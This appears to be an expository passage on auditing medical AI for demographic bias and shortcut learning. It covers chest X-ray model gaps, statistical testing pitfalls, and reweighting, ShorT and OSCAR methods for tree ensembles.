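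A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), found that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that these gaps were larger than radiologists'. The model also encoded race more strongly than radiologists could recognise it. The gaps are therefore a practical concern, but this kind of comparison can't show whether the encoding caused them.

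Two statistical results support Lotfinia and colleagues' caution. When they pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, compared with none within either hospital. The pooled difference may therefore come from differences between the hospitals, which treated different proportions of each racial group. They also reassigned race at random among patients. Using a test that treated every X-ray as independent, they still found a significant difference in false positive rate 52% of the time, because many patients had several X-rays. When they resampled whole patients instead, they found one 5% of the time, as expected.

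But a non-significant difference in AUROC may still be real. At the first hospital, the typical gap between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060, and the test could usually detect only gaps above 0.082. The explanation also doesn't extend to age. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others, and changing the threshold can't correct that difference.

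Even for race, Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds, and such thresholds might not work at another hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe a network that wrongly declared men and women healthy at almost the same rate at one hospital. At another, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Equal error rates can also mean worse calibration. Among the networks that identify healthy X-rays, those with the smallest gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have the largest gaps in calibration.

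### Which tests work on tree ensembles?

One can test a suspected shortcut by predicting the outcome from it alone, changing its link to the outcome, or holding it constant. These tests require only predictions, outcomes and a record of the suspected shortcut, so they work on tree ensembles, and a hospital can even apply them to a proprietary model whose inputs it can't see.

Suppose the suspected shortcut is the number of lactate tests. The hospital would first check how well that number alone predicts death. It would then reweight the patients in the test set so that those who died had no more lactate tests than those who survived, and measure how far the model's AUROC fell. Finally, it would calculate the AUROC among patients with exactly one lactate test. If the model still ranked those patients well, it must be using something besides the number of tests. If it didn't, the hospital would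 need to rule out that these patients are simply harder to tell apart.

ShorT in its original form needs a neural network, because a tree ensemble has no shared layer whose encoding a developer could strengthen or weaken. The same idea can be applied to trees through resampling or reweighting, which Brown and colleagues mention as other ways to intervene. A developer could retrain the ensemble on several versions of the data, each with a different link between the suspected shortcut and the outcome, and check whether the gap in error rates changes too. Wang and colleagues did this with two versions when they reweighted their opioid treatment data, and the racial gap in false alarms narrowed far more than when they deleted race. Removing a column is therefore a poor substitute for reweighting if other columns carry similar information.

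OSCAR requires images in which the same region shows roughly the same part of the body. For tabular data, a developer could instead rank features by SHAP value in three models: the audited model, a model that predicts the suspected shortcut, and a balanced baseline. However, Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR only on images, and the developer would first have to group correlated features, as with any importance ranking.
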